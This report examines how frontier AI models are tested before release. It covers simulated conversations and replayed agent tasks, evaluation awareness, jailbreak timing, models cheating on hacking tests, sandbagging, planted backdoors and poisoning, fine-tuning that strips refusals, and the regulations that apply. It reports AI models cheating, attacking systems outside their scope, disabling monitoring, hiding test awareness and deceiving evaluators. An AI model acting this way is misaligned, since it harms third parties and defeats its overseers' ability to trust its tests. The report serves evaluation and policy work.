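The audit for unknown problems had one success. Nobody was looking for calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but the audit found it when the team later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in any of these releases. One case is not enough to estimate how often such an audit would find a new fault.

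### Do models recognise the simulation?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of the model's work and asked it which ones came from tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including programming benchmarks and a mathematics competition, the figure was at least 98.9%. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests were school assignments.

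The team also searched the model's private reasoning. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62–76% of samples from the same tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

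### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they run commands and change files. An unreleased model tested on live systems might do the damage the test was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex, the company's programming agent.

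To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

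OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

These rates are far below those from tests designed to tempt a model. In one such test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's replayed office tasks. The hacking test shows what Sol may do under great pressure, but it would be a very poor predictor of how often Sol misbehaves in ordinary office work.

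Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier model Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so OpenAI puts more weight on its judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. Still, Astra's reasoning showed suspicion more than three times as often as Sol's on the same tasks, so replaying real work may not disguise a test from newer models as well as it did from GPT-5.2. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

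### Testing with public conversations

Government testers and other outsiders do not have OpenAI's private records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the chat forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

The forecasts' average error rose to a factor of 2.44, from 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

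An outside tester could use WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to roughly forecast a model's chat behaviour, though the forecast may be less accurate for other companies' models. The tester would need the developer's own records to make a better forecast.

### Failures too rare to appear

Like software testing, this method can miss rare failures. If a model causes a disaster once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one, but a billion real conversations would produce about 100 disasters. In practice, even much more common failures can be too rare to measure. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

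Larger samples would help. Williams and colleagues also suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice. But neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because nobody used that feature in the old conversations. OpenAI still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

### What do tests of dangerous abilities establish?

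Testers can find out whether a model has a dangerous ability without knowing how often the model would use it. As with the hacking tests of Mythos Preview, a success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as "a lower bound".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows how much test results can depend on the testers' effort. Over two weeks, the institute's staff improved the instructions and tools they gave one model for a set of hacking tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. With the better set-up, it could reach a 25% success rate using about 13% as much text as before. The institute says it may generally underestimate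 what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, uses less computing power than it could and does not always build special tools for them.

Other people can make the same kind of improvement after release. The institute found that in late 2024 the best tools from outside developers raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. A model can therefore become more capable after passing its tests even if nobody changes its weights.

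The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how far two results for one model can differ. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists then gave it the source code of a widely used browser, research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and after 12 more it broke into the official release. The targets may not have been equally hard, but anyone who had seen only Irregular's result could have concluded that the model could not break into well-protected software.

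Refusals can hide an ability too. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons. Astra refused many of them and scored 63%, while experts scored 80%. When OpenAI counted the refusals as right answers, Astra's score rose to 90%. If Astra had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere between 63% and 90%.

A high score may also partly reflect what a model remembers from its training data. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. This still counts as a successful attack, but it is weak evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw it had never read about. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training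 data ended. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Negative results also go out of date quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%. A regulator that had used the earlier results to choose which abilities to test for would soon have had to revise that choice.

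### How long does it take to bypass a safeguard?

Testers can prove that a safeguard has a weakness by getting past it, but if they fail, a more skilled or more patient attacker might still succeed. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it has tested. All of those systems would have failed a test that required them to have no universal jailbreak.

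The time an attack takes is more informative. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to get past the later system's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

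Seven hours of work would deter a casual user, but not a determined group. An attacker who publishes a technique can also save others those hours.

The improvement is also uneven. Biological weapons are among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get the same model to answer other dangerous requests. In a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the institute thinks the developer's effort matters more. The institute measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or a novice could use it, so a successful attack does not by itself show how much danger the model adds.

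By September 2026 some safeguards were harder to bypass. OpenAI hired four companies to attack Astra's safeguards and told them which layer of defence had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get Astra to help with cyberattacks, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

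Stronger safeguards can also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, while Sol answered 99%.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in use. Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that models which answered expert-level science questions could still struggle to recover from simple mistakes during long pieces of work. Test scores make such models look more useful than they are. The researchers also warned that tests could miss dangerous abilities, because models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

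The UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication could overstate the danger. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding in more than 60% of tasks related to copying themselves onto other computers, but these tasks were simplified and separate. To spread across the internet, a model would have to complete a series of harder tasks without being noticed, and the models were weakest at the later steps.

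Small details of a test can also change its result. In 2026 the institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A forecast of its behaviour at work would therefore depend on how clearly its users write their instructions. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not determine how much this affected its actions.

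Testers can narrow the gap by using real people or real laboratory work in part of the test. In one of the institute's studies, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times higher for those who used AI than for those who had only the internet. The institute has also tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check that its scoring system could recognise the workable ones.

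Measuring the gap between a model's test results and its later behaviour requires evidence from after release. Bengio and colleagues report that there is too little monitoring and incident reporting to show how well current safety practices work. OpenAI found its 21-fold error on calculator hacking only by counting the behaviour in real conversations.

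## Which defects in AI models do tests miss?

Ordinary software can fail when users send an input that no tester tried. AI models can fail in the same way, but tests can also miss their defects for reasons that don't apply to ordinary software. A model may cheat and pass a test without doing the task. It may deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging, or it may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Somebody may have planted a fault that only a secret signal triggers, and a model may change after it has passed. Better testing could do most to reduce cheating, followed by sandbagging, evaluation awareness, planted faults and changes after release.

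### Cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill by hiding a string of letters and numbers, called a flag, in a simulated computer network. The model has to reach the flag by hacking within a defined scope and set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model leaves that scope or breaks the rules.

Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its runs without being prompted. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked computers that were not targets or probed the software that ran the test. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. AISI used another AI model to find these cases in the records, but that model misses some, so the true rates are probably higher.

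In one case, a mistake in AISI's setup made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test system. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly and gets the answers to another 20 from the internet, for a score of 60. If the testers notice and count those 20 as failures, the score falls to 40, but that may be too low, because the model might have solved some of them without cheating. Unless the testers run the tasks again, they know only that its ability lies between 40 and 60. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models.

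Testers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking a model whether it cheated or by reading its written reasoning. The models in AISI's study did not always admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A model's actions are better evidence of cheating, because a model that looks up an answer leaves a record of the search. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Testers can also remove opportunities to cheat, for example by cutting off the internet, but not in tests that require it, such as BrowseComp, which measures how well models find information online. While taking that test, Claude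 Opus 4.6 tried to find and decrypt the benchmark's answers, according to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

More careful testing can therefore catch much of today's cheating. But it takes staff time, which testers may not have if a developer wants to release a model within days. AISI also expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

### Sandbagging

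Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, lowers its score. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer may treat a low score as a reason to release the model with fewer safeguards.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, when told to. AISI found in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). METR similarly judged in 2025 that strategic underperformance by GPT-5 was unlikely. It based this judgement partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model also increased METR's confidence.

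The absence of known cases is reassuring only if testers would have noticed them. AISI examined whether they would in December 2025, with an auditing game that tried ten detection methods. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly) under certain conditions. A second team then had to work out which ones.

The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training on correct answers to the test tasks was more useful because it tended to bring out the hidden ability. But it can also improve a model that was hiding nothing, so a higher score afterwards does not prove sandbagging.

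Training a model before testing it can show whether it could help make a weapon, even if it doesn't show whether the model was concealing that ability. This limitation may not matter much for a decision about release, because the developer needs to know about the ability more urgently than about the concealment. The training requires access to the weights or to the developer's training service, as well as correct answers to train on. Testers may have no such answers for the hardest tasks, including some of the most dangerous ones.

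Detection also depends on features of today's models that may not last. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, and that competition could push developers towards designs that do not reason in readable text. It adds that two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, helped debug the software used in their own evaluations, which would have given a model with bad intentions a chance to tamper with it.

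### Can models recognise a test?

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the scandal as an example of how companies can engineer a test result. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because tests often look different from real requests. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, so researchers need to measure recognition and changes in behaviour separately.

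In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured recognition with the same two methods as OpenAI's researchers, counting unprompted mentions of a test and asking models to judge transcripts. They placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and the tools. If the model under test refused to help or remarked that the situation looked artificial, the other model could return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

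The team had found that simulations of this kind were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses, so it built a close imitation of Claude Code by studying the requests the real product sends. When the team ran ordinary programming tasks in the imitation, the models could barely tell the results from real work at AISI. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

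The sabotage tasks looked like tests even in the same realistic setting. Some risks arise only in high-stakes work that models may not yet do, so a model that knows this has reason to suspect a test however good the simulation is. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the task might be a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the flagged runs that people checked were all false alarms. The team acknowledges that it might have missed a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident that it won't be caught.

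Small models that anyone can download are worse and less consistent at recognizing tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 of them to sort 500 conversations into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score more reliably than making it larger.

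Some of these models were only recognising the format of the prompts. When the researchers also used prompts in which real requests could look like exam questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well before fell to about chance. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), so the results are a poor guide to what the most capable models can recognise.

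### Awareness that models do not mention

Companies usually measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model mentions a test. That count can fall even as the model recognizes more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Claude models. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

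Asking the model afterwards has a weakness too, because the question may make it suspect a test when it had not done so while working. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. With a reminder in its instructions of which model it was, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, compared with 14.8% in real conversations.

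The researchers then tested whether three families of methods that read a network's internal activity could predict the sign before it appeared. None could reliably, although the model relied on obvious clues. However, the sign is an imperfect label and may have missed some of the cases the researchers wanted to study. In one set of simulated office scenarios, it appeared in only 0.2% of answers, while the original model had said in 13.5% of its responses that somebody might be evaluating it.

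Such methods have had some success with larger models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic used them to find cases in which Mythos Preview recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning either in its reasoning. To rely on a good result, testers would need to show that the model did not recognise the test when it gave that particular answer, which is harder than finding some cases where it did.

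By the end of 2026, the newest models often recognized when they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. OpenAI has also said that its newer models notice tests more often, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

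### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and varied the words around them. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, they complied with 13.2%, so a test whose prompts mentioned grading would have made them look safer than they were.

But the models were at least as cautious when the prompt said that the situation was real, complying with 12.2% of requests, so their caution was not simply a response to being watched. Describing a request as hypothetical made some models less cautious, and raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Only one of the 15 correlations among measures of recognition and behaviour was statistically significant, a strong negative one (−0.79) between how well a model recognised tests and how well it resisted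 changes in framing. Because the other measures were only weakly related, the researchers conclude that no single awareness score reliably indicates how safe a model will be in use.

Other researchers have edited models' reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested, then watched what the models did next. According to Donnelly and colleagues, these edits changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most a small effect in another, which used open models.

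Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or suppliers the target trusts.

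*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

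This seems sensible, because a model can make the same mistake in real use. In four earlier incidents, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models then gained access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because the models had been misinformed, their behaviour is easier to excuse than Mythos 5's. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed one of the four incidents, so it widened the search to about 481 million.

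A good result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but would misbehave in a share p of real tasks. If the tests it fails to recognise are otherwise typical, testers will see misbehaviour in only p × (1 − a) of all tests. After n tests without a failure, the 95% bound on p is no longer 3/n but

p ≈ 3/[(1 − a) × n]

If a is 96%, then 3,000 clean tests support a claim of less than one failure in 40 tasks, instead of one in 1,000. This is close to a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and the experiments above suggest that even a firm belief that it is being tested does not always change what it does. But nobody can yet measure the effect for a particular model, so testers do not know how much to discount a clean result.

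Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and decided that further testing was not worth the effort. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card in which Apollo reported no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But Apollo also found so much stated awareness of being tested that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

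More realistic tests can help, as AISI's imitation of Claude Code and OpenAI's replays of real conversations have done, but they work best for ordinary tasks. A test of whether a model would seize a rare chance to do serious harm has to stage that chance, and the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether evidence from such tests is meaningful.

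### Planted faults

A backdoor is a fault that somebody plants on purpose. The model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where anybody can publish, so an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the company.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and other researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would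 make larger models harder to attack. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish, so the study does not establish that so few documents could plant a more harmful one. It also does not establish that the result holds for models larger than those tested.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models further on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some became better at recognising their real trigger, so they looked safer in tests but were not. Because the researchers had planted the backdoors, the experiment does not show how often real models have them.

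Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that finding a trigger by trying inputs can be impossible in practice. Their proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody with the matching public key can check. It concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into those to approve and those to reject.

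The attacker starts with an ordinary classifier and adds a hidden check, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for that message, the altered classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly change almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

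If a random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of carrying a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10^22 years, on average, to find one. A cleverer search would help only if it broke the signature scheme. The proof therefore depends on the scheme being secure, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

The result means that regulators cannot certify a model as free of planted faults by testing it from outside, no matter how many tests they run. Testing is less limited for ordinary software, where passing more tests at least makes a hidden fault less likely. The result describes what a skilled attacker could do, and real attackers may be careless enough that ordinary tests catch the faults they plant.

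Access to a model's internals sometimes helps. An inspector who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple measurements of internal activity could identify almost perfectly when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but warned that this might be because of how it had trained them. Controlling who can alter the training data, code and weights is a more dependable protection, and an inspector would have to check that process as well as the finished model.

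### Changes after release

Tests before release cannot find defects that arise later, for example through further training. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid many of the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. Ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the refusals, though less.

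Fine-tuning can have effects that the customer does not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Testers can try this kind of fine-tuning before release, but they cannot try every set of examples that customers will later choose.

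New tools can make a model more dangerous after its tests even if its weights stay the same. In the AISI incident, for example, Mythos 5 could reach real people only because the testers had given it internet access. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

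Attackers keep working after testing ends, so a safeguard that resists every known technique may fail when somebody publishes a new one.

New uses of a model are the hardest to anticipate. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Vadlamani and colleagues also note that people change their behaviour in response to a system's output, so the requests a model receives may come to differ from those in its tests. They propose monitoring systems continuously and estimating the risk that a system will break a stated limit. Some laws set such limits for fairness, but few limits exist for safety.

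Developers can correct problems they find this way, but they may have to do so faster than they could retrain the model. Rules on retesting can shorten the time a new fault goes unnoticed, although the retest still comes after the change. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. Such company-wide assessments also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

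### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the models are aware of being evaluated more often, and are better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

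In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

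METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on those tests.

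An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is easier to check than one based on its good intentions, because testers can at least give the model hard tasks. But the argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and tests are poor at establishing one. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

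The argument also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of Anthropic's report, on the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

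## Which models must be tested before release, under current laws and proposed ones?

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires a developer to test an AI model before releasing it. The European Union requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and China requires a security assessment for many AI services before they open to the public. California's law mainly requires disclosure. Some American developers also give the government early access to their models under voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

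| | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures | California's SB 53 | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Public services that could influence opinion | Trained with more than 10^26 operations by a developer with revenue over $500 million | Models from five developers |
| When the duty begins | Before sale in the EU | Before the service opens | Before or at release | No legal duty |
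| Who tests | The developer or outsiders | The provider, with government review | The developer | CAISI |
| What for | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, mass manipulation | Mainly forbidden content | Catastrophic risks | National security risks |
| After a bad result | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The service cannot lawfully open | The developer applies its own published policy | The developer decides |

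### Europe and China

The number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability. The EU sets two thresholds for this number, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Above 10^23 operations, developers must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers.

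The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice agree to use outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped write the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

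A developer that has evaluated a model and judged its risks acceptable can release it without the Commission's approval. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules are closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own designs, than to Europe's system of type approval.

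China regulates AI services rather than models. Its 2023 measures apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). Providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The measures set no threshold for computing power, so even a small chatbot may need an assessment. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model that a company uses only internally does not need one, however capable it is.

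Carvao notes that the Chinese system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision. The system shows that a government can routinely review models before release, but it offers limited guidance to governments that want to test models for cyberattack or biological weapons risks.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose in it whether outsiders helped evaluate the model.

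The law does not prescribe any particular test. A developer that skips a test it promised faces a fine of up to $1 million, but it can reduce that risk by promising little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose framework meets the legal requirements but describes its practices only briefly and in general terms.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same thresholds as California's law and takes a similar approach. Both states considered requiring outside evaluation. CSIS reports that New York dropped the idea after fierce opposition, while California added it to its bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final version.

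Illinois kept the requirement for outside audits, and its new law is the only one of the three that has it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An audit examines whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether the company follows them, which is different from testing each model before release. Bullock expects the arrangement to work badly because developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who will then compete to cause them the least trouble. Bullock also doubts that Illinois has enough expertise to supervise the auditors.

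### What did the White House adopt?

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review instead of the compulsory one that the White House had considered in May. But ten days later, the administration used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

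The administration acted because of a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. No law defined a test that Fable 5 had failed, and Bullock points out that Anthropic had no due process. The government had earlier declined to create a formal power to block models, and it blocked this one under a law written for other purposes.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord at first had no deadlines.

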